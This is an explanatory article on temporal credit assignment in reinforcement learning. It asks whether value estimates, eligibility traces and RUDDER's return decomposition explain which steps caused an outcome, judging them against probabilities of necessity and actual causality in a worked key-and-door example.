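# Using temporal credit assignment to explain which steps caused an agent's outcome

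## What is temporal credit assignment, and why read it as an explanation?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step in a sequence of decisions contributed to a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical feedback signal (the reward). In most interesting tasks, the reward comes late and for the whole sequence of actions, so it doesn't show how much each action contributed.

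A chess player makes perhaps forty moves and then learns only whether the game was won, lost or drawn. One of those moves may have won the game, others made no difference, and one or two may have been blunders that the opponent failed to punish. The player can't tell from the result alone which moves were which. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described this difficulty in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) still starts from his question of how a learner should distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

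The simplest way to assign credit is to divide it equally among the decisions. If a win took a million decisions, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this could work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that a learner of this sort would be weak at solving problems. His example was R. M. Friedberg's machine, which tried to learn to write very short computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions of the successful program more likely to appear again. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky's explanation was that single instructions achieve nothing by themselves, so credit has to go to groups of instructions. The same problem arises whenever one step helps only because of another.

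### The terms

An episode (or trajectory) is one complete run of an agent, with its states, actions and rewards in order: s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, and so on. A state is the situation the agent is in when it acts.

The return is the sum of the rewards. Counting from step t, it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1 there is no discount and the return is a plain sum.

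The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A policy can be deterministic, with one action at probability 1, or it can leave the choice partly to chance.

Value is a forecast. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it goes on following its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Here E stands for the average over all the ways the rest of the episode could go, including the agent's own later choices and whatever chance there is in the environment. The action value fixes the next action as well and then lets the policy take over:

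Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The two fit together, because the value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a). Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than what the policy does in that state on average. A chess move can therefore have a high action value and an advantage near zero, if the position was already winning and most moves kept it so.

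Outside toy problems, nobody knows these quantities exactly. Agents estimate them with a critic, a model (today usually a neural network) that learns from experience to predict value: V̂(s) ≈ V(s) or Q̂(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a). Anyone who treats these estimates as facts about an episode also accepts the critic's errors.

The last concept is the credit signal, which is any number a learning method assigns to a step to set how strongly to reinforce it. Action values and advantages are two of many credit signals. Pignatelli and colleagues write them all as a function K(c, a, g), which takes a context c, an action a and a goal g and returns a measure of the action's influence on the goal. The methods differ most in what the context contains. For an action value, it is just the state at the moment of acting, so the same move in the same position gets the same number whether the player went on to win or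 lose. Other methods add information about what happened afterwards, so the number for the same move depends on how the game ended.

### Why a credit looks like an explanation

Someone who has watched an agent fail, or succeed in a strange way, usually wants to know which step was responsible. An answer to that question is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the fact for an agent whose inner workings people cannot simply read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses "intrinsic" for policies that people can interpret by design, such as a short set of rules, and "post-hoc" for explanations generated after training, whatever form the policy takes. The survey also sorts the field by what researchers try to explain: the whole policy, a single action, or a particular sequence of interactions between agent and environment. A finished episode belongs to the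 last category, which has received the least attention, with 13 of the 238 papers that the survey counts as directly within the field.

Four of the 13 identify the elements of a sequence that mattered most in reaching or missing an objective. One of them, EDGE, learns to predict the final reward of an episode and then marks the important time-steps, such as those that led to a defeat in the video game Pong. Some credit-assignment methods do nearly the same thing for training: they learn to predict the return and then divide it among the steps. Both kinds of method produce one number per step, and readers focus on the largest.

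The likeness also appears in how researchers state the credit problem. Pignatelli and colleagues collect several paraphrases of Minsky and find that they agree, at least informally. Johan Ferret phrased it in 2022 as "Given an observed outcome, how much did previous actions contribute to its realization?" An accident investigator could ask the same question. But in 2021 Thomas Mesnard and colleagues wrote of measuring an action's influence on future rewards. Ferret's question looks back from an outcome that has occurred, while theirs looks ahead from an action to everything that might follow, most of which will never happen. A method can do well on one question and badly on the other, and papers on credit assignment do not always make clear which one their results address.

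An example in Pignatelli and colleagues' survey makes the best case for reading credit as an explanation. The agent's first action alone decides whether it gets the reward. Once it has taken the right first action, anything it does next is optimal, so a list of optimal actions would include later ones that made no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues want credit to carry information about how necessary an action was, which is very close to what a person means by saying that a step mattered. Yet they describe the relation that a learner estimates between action and outcome as pure association, and they class action values as measures of statistical correlation. They think causal influence would be more reliable and would hold up better when the agent's experience changes, but is much harder to learn from experience.

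### Two purposes

A training algorithm uses credit to decide what to change. In the commonest family of methods, the policy gradient, each step's credit multiplies a small push on the policy:

change in the policy ∝ credit × ∇ log π(a | s)

The second factor is the direction that makes the action more probable. High credit therefore raises the action's probability, and negative credit lowers it. The algorithm repeats this over thousands or millions of episodes, and only the sum of the updates has to be correct.

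Credits can be good enough for training without explaining any single outcome. Suppose a chess program learns by giving every move the full result of the game, and it can also adjust its cap between moves, which has no effect on play. After a win, adjusting the cap gets as much credit as the winning sacrifice. This only adds noise to training, because the program also wins games in which it leaves its cap alone. Over many games, the pushes towards and away from adjusting the cap cancel, while the pushes towards good moves add up. But someone who read the credits from a single game as an explanation would wrongly conclude that adjusting the cap helped win it.

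Adding the same constant to the credit of every action in a state also leaves the average policy update unchanged, because the probabilities of the actions must sum to 1, so Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0. An algorithm can therefore train on action values or on advantages, which differ by such a constant, and move the policy in the same direction on average. For training, the choice between them matters only for reducing noise. But the credit for a given step can be very different in the two cases, even in sign, so a person who wants to know whether a move helped or hurt needs to know which one answers that question.

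An explanation has to be right about one case. It need not improve anything, and it may concern an agent that nobody will train again. Training credits could still make good explanations, and the more accurate they are at each step, the less they rely on errors cancelling out. But good training results are not evidence that they explain well. Research on explanation has not always supplied that evidence either. Saulières finds that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of any other method.

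### The key episode

One small example, with every probability known, makes it possible to check each credit signal against the truth. An agent makes three choices, each at even odds. First it takes a key or leaves it. Then it waves or does not wave. Then it opens door A or door B. The only reward comes at the end and is either 1 or 0, with no discount, and its probability depends on the key and the door:

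| Key | Door | Probability that the reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | A | 0.8 |
| Taken | B | 0 |
| Left | A | 0.2 |
| Left | B | 0.2 |

Waving changes nothing. It is the cap from the chess example.

In the episode we want to explain, the agent takes the key, waves, opens door A and receives a reward of 1. This exact episode occurs with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1.

The values follow by working backwards from the doors. An agent that holds the key and opens door A can expect 0.8, and one that holds the key and opens door B can expect 0. Before it chooses, the agent with the key is equally likely to do either, so the value of being there with the key is

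0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The wave leaves this figure alone, so it is 0.4 both before the agent waves and after. Without the key both doors are worth 0.2, and the value is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

At the start the agent is as likely to take the key as to leave it, which gives

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

In the observed episode, the expected return therefore rises from 0.3 at the start to 0.4 once the agent has the key, stays at 0.4 through the wave, and rises to 0.8 when the agent opens door A. The final rise, from 0.8 to the actual reward of 1, is luck rather than the result of any choice, because door A gives a reward of 1 four times in five.

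These values depend on the agent's policy as well as its situation. Pignatelli and colleagues note that picking up a key means little if the agent does not go on to open the door. In this example, if the agent always opened door A when it had the key, having the key would be worth 0.8. If it always opened door B, the key would be worth 0, and leaving it behind, at 0.2, would be better. The value of 0.4 is an average of these two cases. In the episode being explained, though, we know in hindsight that the agent opened door A. Credit signals differ in whether they use that knowledge or keep the average.

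The example also deliberately lets an agent without the key get the reward one time in five, so we can't tell from the record of the run whether the agent would have got the reward without the key. We can give at most a probability, and we need a causal test of the step to find the right one.

The same questions apply to every method. What number does it give to taking the key, to waving and to opening door A, and how does it calculate them? Does the wave get zero in this one episode, or only on average over many? Does the key's number reflect only the door the agent opened, or also the door it might have opened? Which step, if any, gets the lucky 0.2? Does a high number for a step mean that the reward would probably not have come without it?

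## What must be true for a step to have caused the outcome?

Which step caused the reward in a finished episode is a question about actual causality, which concerns particular events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes it, as philosophers do, from type causality, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer." That claim can be true even if smoking did not cause a particular man's cancer.

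### Average effects and single cases

For a reinforcement learning agent, the general claim is that the step changes the expected return. In the key episode, the expected return is 0.4 with the key and 0.2 without it, so taking the key has an average effect of +0.2. An experimenter could measure this effect by running many episodes, forcing the agent to take the key in half of them, and comparing the average returns.

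That 0.2 averages over both doors. At door A, which the agent opened, the key adds 0.6 (0.8 with it, 0.2 without), which is closer to what we want. But 0.6 is still an average over the chance outcomes at door A, and we know that in our episode the door gave a reward.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) distinguish two probability distributions in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. The interventional distribution describes what to expect if we act in a certain way. The counterfactual distribution describes what would have happened if we had acted differently, given what did happen.

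An action's average effect can be small even when it certainly caused a particular outcome. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) illustrates this with an invented lawsuit about Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment that assigned patients at random, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the drug seems to account for only an eighth of the deaths among those who got it. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 in 1,000 takers died compared with 28 in 1,000 non-takers. Yet the drug certainly killed Mr. A. The experiment implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The non-takers who died already make up 1.4% of all patients (28 in 2,000), so they are everyone who would have died without the drug. Mr. A was not among them, so he would have survived without it.

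### The but-for test and structural causal models

The usual test for a single case comes from the law, where A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a patient has to show that the injury would not have occurred but for the doctor's breach of the standard of care. In the key example, the test is whether the agent would have missed the reward if it had left the key behind. Nobody can go back and run that episode, so the answer has to come from a model of how it would have gone.

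A structural causal model has four parts. The endogenous variables V are the quantities determined inside the model. The exogenous variables U are background and chance terms determined outside it. F is a set of functions, one for each endogenous variable, that compute the variable's value from its direct causes and its own chance term. P(U) is the probability distribution of U. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from U.

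Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* compares structural equations to assignment statements in a computer program. In its example, a forest fire F starts if there is lightning L or if someone drops a lit match M. To find what would have happened without lightning, we replace the equation for L with L = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged, so F depends only on M. Setting F to 0 in the same way does not change L.

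Any decision process fits this form. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, write the next state as Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ), a function of the state, the action and a chance term. For the key episode we need four equations:

K (key) = first coin flip
W (wave) = second coin flip
D (door) = third coin flip
R (reward) = f(K, D, U)

The wave does not appear in the equation for the reward.

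To work out a counterfactual, we first use the observed episode to infer what the chance terms must have been. We then replace the equation for the step in question with the alternative and solve the equations again with the same chance terms. For the key, we know how all three coins fell, and we know that U took one of the values for which f(taken, A, U) = 1. We set K to "left" and compute f(left, A, U).

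This procedure needs to hold the later choices fixed. If we removed the wave and re-ran the rest of the episode with new random draws, the value at that point would be 0.4, so the agent would miss the reward with probability 0.6, mostly by opening door B. We would then report that the wave was probably necessary, even though the misses came only from the new draws.

Chance usually prevents a plain yes or no, and the answer becomes a probability. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both did occur:

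PN = P(Yₓ′ = false | X = true, Y = true)

Yₓ′ stands for the value that the outcome Y would have had without the action X.

### What the data can't settle

We still can't compute the answer for the key, because we don't have the whole of f. We know that door A pays 80% of the time with the key and 20% of the time without it. We don't know whether the draws that pay without the key are among those that pay with it. Here are three mechanisms, all consistent with the example:

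- A single draw decides both cases. U is a random number between 0 and 1. With the key, door A pays if U is at most 0.8, and without it if U is at most 0.2. The agent got the reward, so U was somewhere between 0 and 0.8, and in a quarter of that range it would have got the reward without the key too. The probability of necessity is 0.75.
- The two cases have independent draws. Success with the key then carries no information about what would have happened without it, which is still a reward one time in five. The probability of necessity is 0.8.
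- The cases are opposed. With the key, door A pays if U is at most 0.8, and without it only if U is above 0.8. Every success with the key would have been a failure without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

An observer could watch a million episodes under each mechanism and find no difference, because the agent either takes the key or leaves it in each episode, so nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same draw. Oberst and Sontag show the same thing for a step with four possible next states. They construct two mechanisms that have identical transition probabilities, but after the same observed step, one implies that a different action would have led to state 3, and the other that it would have led to state 4.

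What we can do is work out how far the answer could vary. Tian and Pearl do this with linear programming, but for one binary step it takes only a little arithmetic. With door A fixed, every possible draw belongs to one of four types, and the mechanisms differ in how often each type occurs:

| Type of draw | Single draw | Independent draws | Opposed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays with or without the key | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
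| Pays only with the key | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Pays only without the key | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Never pays | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first two rows must add up to 0.8, the success rate with the key. The first and third must add up to 0.2, the rate without it. So the first row can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the second anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The probability of necessity is the second row's share of all the draws that pay with the key, which puts it between 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 0.8/0.8 = 1. The general formula, where y′ means that the outcome did not occur, is

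max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

It holds when nothing influences both the action and the outcome. That is true of the key, which the agent takes on a coin flip, but not of Mr. A's drug. The limits are sharp, meaning that only further assumptions can narrow them.

One such assumption is monotonicity, which means that taking the key never turns a success into a failure. The third row is then empty, and the result is exactly 0.75. Epidemiologists often report the same ratio, (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, as the fraction of cases due to an exposure. Tian and Pearl object that it is only a lower limit unless monotonicity holds. They add that courts have often accepted a doubled risk as proof that an exposure was "more probable than not" responsible, and that this test is conservative if there is no confounding. Taking the key quadruples the chance of success at door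 A, so it meets that standard under every mechanism.

Whether 0.75 or 0.8 is the better figure depends on facts outside the table of probabilities. If the reward depends on how stiff the lock is that day, and an agent without a key can force the door only when the lock is very loose, a single draw is the natural model. If an agent without a key succeeds only when a guard happens to let it in, independent draws fit better. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) builds a credit method on a structural causal model and assumes independent draws. It notes that this assumption "does not constrain the MDP, only its SCM representation". Because the assumption restricts the causal model and not the decision process, data from the process can't show that the assumption is right.

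In longer episodes the gap can be much wider. Lally and colleagues compute limits over every causal model that fits a given process. They warn that without further assumptions the limits can run from 0 to 1, and that looseness at each step compounds over the episode. In one small example, a state leads to two others with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. After they observe a transition from a different state, the counterfactual probability of each could be anything from 0 to 1. The popular Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced, gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally and colleagues find those figures odd because they make an outcome more likely after it could have occurred and didn't. They rule this out by assuming a form of monotonicity. They also assume counterfactual stability, under which the outcome changes only if the new action makes the alternative more likely relative to the observed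 outcome. Together the two assumptions give exactly 0.4 and 0.6. These results assume the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the limits to processes whose probabilities are uncertain, as they are when an agent's environment is known only from data.

### The door and the wave

Opening door A was necessary with probability 1, because an agent that holds the key and opens door B never gets the reward, whatever the draw. This result requires no assumption about chance. The formula also gives (0.8 − 0)/0.8 = 1.

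Waving was necessary with probability 0, because it does not enter the equation for the reward. Success rates alone would not establish this. An agent with the key that opens door A succeeds 80% of the time whether or not it waved, and from two equal rates of 0.8, Tian and Pearl's formula gives limits of 0 and 0.25. The upper limit is above 0 because waving could rescue some runs and ruin just as many others. Knowing how the episode works rules that out. More generally, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even an incomplete diagram of what influences what can tighten those limits.

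| Step | Average effect on the return | Probability of necessity in this episode |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | +0.2 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Waving | 0 | 0 |
| Opening door A, with the key | +0.8 | 1 |

### When the but-for test fails

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would call it the cause. The probability of necessity has the same defect. Tian and Pearl themselves call it too crude for scenarios with several stages, where the definition must include the process leading from cause to effect.

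Halpern and Pearl's definition repairs the test by running it under altered circumstances. In a given model with given chance terms, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both the event and the outcome happened. Second, the variables off the causal path can be set so that changing X removes the outcome, while keeping X at its actual value still produces it, even if we return any of the variables on the path to their actual values. Third, the cause contains nothing superfluous, so "throwing the rock and sneezing" doesn't count. Suzy's throw passes because the bottle's shattering depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. To exclude Billy's throw, the model needs variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw but we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value, which is no, his throw doesn't shatter the bottle, so the second condition fails.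 Halpern's simpler 2015 version only allows other variables to be held at their actual values. He proves that a but-for cause counts as a cause under all versions of the definition.

In the key episode, the stricter test doesn't change the result. The only altered circumstance worth trying is door B, where the agent gets no reward even with the key, so the second condition fails. Picking up the key is therefore an actual cause on exactly the draws where the agent would have lost the reward by leaving it, and the probability that it was an actual cause equals its probability of necessity.

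Under this definition, only endogenous variables can be causes, so the random draw that made door A give a reward is part of the background. If we made the draw an endogenous variable, it would also be a cause, and a necessary one. Halpern and Pearl accept that the answer depends on the choice of variables, and they think the right way to argue about causes is to argue about which model is better.

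Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this yes-or-no notion into a degree. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it, and 0 if the event is not a cause. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any remaining supporter could reverse the result, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which this model predicted people's judgements of responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

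Blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, is the responsibility that an agent could have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. In the single-draw model, taking the key has blame 0.3 for the reward (the term also applies to good outcomes), because the agent will open door A half the time, and the key will then make the difference in 60% of draws. Once we know that the agent opened door A and got the reward, the expected responsibility rises to 0.75.

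These measures are not shares of the outcome, so they can add up to more than 1. The six voters in the close election have a total responsibility of 6 for one victory. In the key episode, the probabilities of necessity add up to between 1.75 and 2, while the return is 1. The sum exceeds the return because the reward needed both the key and the door, so removing either one can lose all of it. A method that splits the return into shares must make them add up to 1. Even if it correctly gives the wave nothing, it must give at least one of the key and the door less than its probability of necessity.

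## Do eligibility traces show which steps mattered?

An eligibility trace is a number that a learner keeps for each state or action it has visited, and it shrinks over time. When an outcome differs from the prediction, the learner corrects its estimate for each visited state or action in proportion to the trace. These credits don't have to add up to the return, so the key and the door can both get full credit.

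### The TD error and TD(λ)

After each step, the learner compares its forecast before the step with the reward it got plus its forecast afterwards. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

A positive error means things went better than the critic predicted. The simplest method, TD(0), changes the critic's prediction by αδₜ, where α is a small step size, and only for the state the agent has just left. Suppose the critic in the key episode is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere. The only error comes at the end, when the reward of 1 arrives, so TD(0) credits only the door. The credit moves back one step each time the agent repeats the episode, and reaches the choice about the key in the third episode.

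TD(λ), which Richard Sutton published in 1988, credits the earlier steps at once. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, set it out as three operations at every time step:

1. Multiply every trace by γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Add 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. Change the value of every state by α × δₜ × its trace.

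A learner that has to credit choices as well as situations keeps a trace for each pair of state and action. A step's credit is then its trace times the error, added up over the episode. (We can leave out α, which scales every step alike.) With no discount and λ = 0.9, the traces in the key episode fade by a factor of 0.9 per step:

| Moment | Trace of taking the key | Trace of waving | Trace of opening door A | TD error |
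|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent waves | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent opens door A | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The credits are therefore 0.81 for the key, 0.9 for waving and 1 for the door, so waving gets more credit than the key even though it was the only action that had no effect.

The credits for the key and the door look reasonable only by coincidence. The key's 0.81 happens to fall within the limits on its probability of necessity, 0.75 to 1. But if the agent had waved before taking the key, waving would have got 0.81 and taking the key 0.9, although neither action's effect would have changed. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the three credits are λ², λ and 1, so taking the key never gets more credit than waving. At λ = 1 all three steps get the same credit, and at λ = 0 only the door gets any.

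*Truncating Temporal Differences* writes the trace as a sum over past visits, where a visit k steps ago contributes (γλ)ᵏ. Because the sum depends only on when the visits happened, the trace records how recently and how often the agent was in a state, or took an action there, but not what effect those visits had.

Frequency matters most in the accumulating trace, the version above, because it grows by 1 at each visit. Suppose the agent takes the key, waves three times without changing its situation, and then opens the door. The accumulating trace for waving is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44, more than twice the door's. *Reinforcement learning with replacing eligibility traces* (Singh and Sutton, 1996) is about the replacing trace, which resets to 1 at each visit, so waving gets 0.9 however often the agent does it. Under both versions, the key's trace falls to 0.66, but its probability of necessity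 does not change.

### What the 0.81 measures

We can get the same credits by looking forward from a step instead of back from an error. The forward view collects all the later errors and shrinks each one according to its distance:

Gₜ^λ = V̂(sₜ) + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is the λ-return, the target towards which TD(λ) moves a state's value. Daley and colleagues note that the two views give the same total update for a visit if the value estimates and the step size stay fixed in the meantime. For the key, the errors are 0, 0 and 1, and the sum is again 0.81.

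The λ-return is also a weighted average of n-step returns, which count the next n actual rewards and use the critic's forecast for the rest. The n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. For the choice about the key, the one-step and two-step returns stop before the reward arrives, so they equal the critic's forecast of 0. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.09. All the longer returns include the reward, and they share the remaining weight of 0.81. The key's credit therefore measures how much weight the λ-return puts on the actual reward rather than on the critic's forecast. For waving, which is one step closer to the reward, that weight is 0.9.

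*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) points out that traces look back from an outcome, which is the direction an explanation needs. But researchers designed traces to be equivalent to the forward view, so traces must assign credit based mainly on time.

### Where traces came from and what they were for

In 1972 the physiologist A. Harry Klopf proposed that neurons act as small hedonists, each maximising a local equivalent of pleasure. He thought that a neuron that had fired would stay eligible to learn for a short time, with its eligibility peaking some time after the event and then falling. In the late 1970s Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to assess the hypothesis, and Sutton joined later. The trace they used in the early 1980s was simpler, jumping to its peak immediately and then decaying.

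Sutton's 1984 thesis described the rule as assigning credit to past actions "according to how recently they were made". Daley and colleagues call this the recency heuristic and consider it reasonable for a learner that knows nothing about its environment, since actions and rewards close together in time are likely to be cause and effect. The trace was a way to bridge delays during learning. Precup, Sutton and Singh's *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* lists its benefits as faster learning, more robustness to hidden states, and a link between TD methods and Monte Carlo methods, which learn from complete returns.

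Giving later TD errors more weight, as Klopf's curve does at first, can make value estimates diverge, even though it might seem a better choice when actions typically take effect after a known delay. Daley and colleagues tested the simplest case, in which each state learns from the TD error one step later and ignores its own. Their environment had two states and no rewards, so the correct value of both was 0. With a discount of 0.9 and a 40% chance of staying put at each step, the estimates kept moving further from 0 unless they started out equal. Daley and colleagues also proved that learning converges whenever the weight on TD errors never increases with delay.

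Traces fade partly because this keeps value learning stable, so the fading is not evidence about what caused any particular reward. Changing the shape of the curve wouldn't fix the explanation. A curve that peaked two steps back would give the most credit to the key in our episode, but to waving if the agent had waved first.

### Do the errors average out?

The credit for waving can cancel out over enough episodes, like the credit for adjusting the cap in the chess example. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) accept this in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* but object to the number of episodes it takes.

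With the critic held at 0, an agent that already has the key gets the reward 40% of the time after waving, so the average credit for waving is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The average credit for not waving is also 0.36. Learning depends on the difference between the two, which is 0. The same comparison correctly favours taking the key (0.324) over leaving it (0.162) and, when the agent has the key, door A (0.8) over door B (0).

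The averaging takes many episodes. To estimate the difference between waving and not waving with a standard error of 0.05, the learner needs about 155 episodes of each kind. Corcoll and colleagues argue that the further back an action lies, the more experience the agent needs to identify its contribution.

Someone who has only one episode to explain can't compare waving with not waving, because in that episode the agent waved. It might seem that the trouble lies with the untrained critic, so suppose instead that the critic knows the exact values. The errors in the episode are then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for the key, 0 for the wave and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the door, and the traces pass the last one back:

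| Step | Trace credit, untrained critic | Trace credit, exact critic | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | 0.81 | 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.586 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Waving | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 |
| Opening door A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The key now ranks only just above the wave. In the episodes where an agent with the key waves and then misses the reward, waving gets 0.9 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.36. Waving's credit averages 0.4 × 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.36 = 0, but it isn't 0 in any single episode. The door's error of 0.6 also includes the lucky 0.2, so the key and the wave both get credit for luck that came after them. Generalised advantage estimation, a common way of computing credits for policy-gradient training, uses the same decayed sum of errors.

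### Attempts to make traces selective

Several researchers have tried to make traces depend on more than the recent past. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, replace the trace of the current episode with the average trace over all the ways the agent could have reached its current state:

z(s) = E[eₜ | sₜ = s]

The motivating example for expected traces also involves a key and a door. When a door leads to an unexpected reward, an ordinary trace credits picking up the key. An expected trace also credits other routes to the same reward, such as a spare key or a different entrance. In a small grid world where the first reward came in the seventh episode, TD(0) updated a single state and TD(λ) updated the path the agent had just taken. Expected traces also updated paths from earlier episodes that had ended without a reward. In a second test, the agent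 reached the same final state through one of up to 128 parallel chains. Prediction errors grew quickly with the number of chains for TD(λ) and more slowly for expected traces. Expected traces also sped up learning in the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

In the key episode, suppose the state at the door records whether the agent has the key but not whether it waved. Every path to that state includes taking the key, so taking the key keeps its credit of 0.81. Only half the paths include waving, so the credit for waving drops to 0.45, the same as for not waving. This is an improvement, because taking the key now gets more credit than waving, and the equal credits for waving and not waving suggest that waving made no difference.

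An expected trace still doesn't describe what happened, since an action the agent didn't take gets the same credit as one it did. It also depends on what the state records. If the state includes the wave, waving gets 0.9 again. Most importantly, an expected trace describes how the agent tends to reach the door, not whether the reward depended on how the agent got there. If door A gave the reward 80% of the time with or without the key, the key would be useless, but its expected trace would still be 0.81.

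Van Hasselt and colleagues call this counterfactual credit assignment, but their counterfactuals are other paths to the same state, whereas the but-for test depends on different outcomes. They prove that an expected trace produces the same average update as an ordinary one, with equal or lower variance, if the state contains everything relevant to the future. It is therefore at best a less noisy version of the same credit, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) criticizes it for keeping the same recency heuristic.

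A second approach gives some states more weight than others. In *Selective Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022) multiply each new contribution to the trace by a weight ω(s), so a state with weight 0 gets no credit. Emphatic TD, an earlier method, is a special case whose weights correct an instability that arises when an agent learns about one policy while following another. Chelu and colleagues show that poorly chosen weights can themselves make learning diverge, even when the agent follows the policy it is learning about. One of their remedies lets λ vary by state and makes the weight proportional to 1 − γλ. A state with weight 0 then has γλ = 1, so older traces don't decay there.

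If we apply this rule to the key episode and give weight 0 to the state in which the agent decides whether to wave, the credits are 0.9 for the key, 0 for waving and 1 for the door. These look like a causal account because we already knew that waving was irrelevant and set its weight to match. Chelu and colleagues choose weights for other reasons. When they added noise to half the observations in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent recovered its original performance once the noisy ones got less weight. Those weights reflect how well the agent could see, not what its actions did. Corcoll and colleagues look for causal knowledge in a language model, and move each reward to the earlier events in the model's explanation of it.

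## How does RUDDER divide a return among steps, and what do the shares mean?

RUDDER is a method of return decomposition (also called reward redistribution), which splits an episode's return into one share per step without changing the total. It trains a network to forecast the return as the episode unfolds and credits each step with the change in the forecast, whereas eligibility traces spread credit according to elapsed time. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) designed RUDDER for tasks in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it.

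### From forecasts to shares

The forecaster is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After each step t it outputs gₜ, its prediction of the final return given the episode so far. The shares are

h₀ = g₀
hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ for every later step

where g₀ is the prediction after the first action. When we add up the shares, everything cancels except the last prediction, g_T. This can differ from the actual return G because the network is wrong, or because chance settled the reward after the last action. RUDDER therefore adds a correction at the end, G − g_T, which brings the total to exactly G. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that early in training nobody can tell the two kinds of discrepancy apart. Without the correction, the shares are only as accurate as the network. In *Visual Causal-chain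 Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER with an LSTM of just 16 hidden units, they add up to the network's own last prediction, which only approximates the return.

A network can predict the return well and still give no credit to the step that mattered. In most tasks the state at the door shows whether the agent has the key, so the network could predict the return from the last state alone, and the last step would get all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To prevent it, they feed the network the differences between consecutive states and actions. The difference in "has the key" is zero except at the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to store that event to predict the reward. They also train the network to predict the return at every step, not just at the end.

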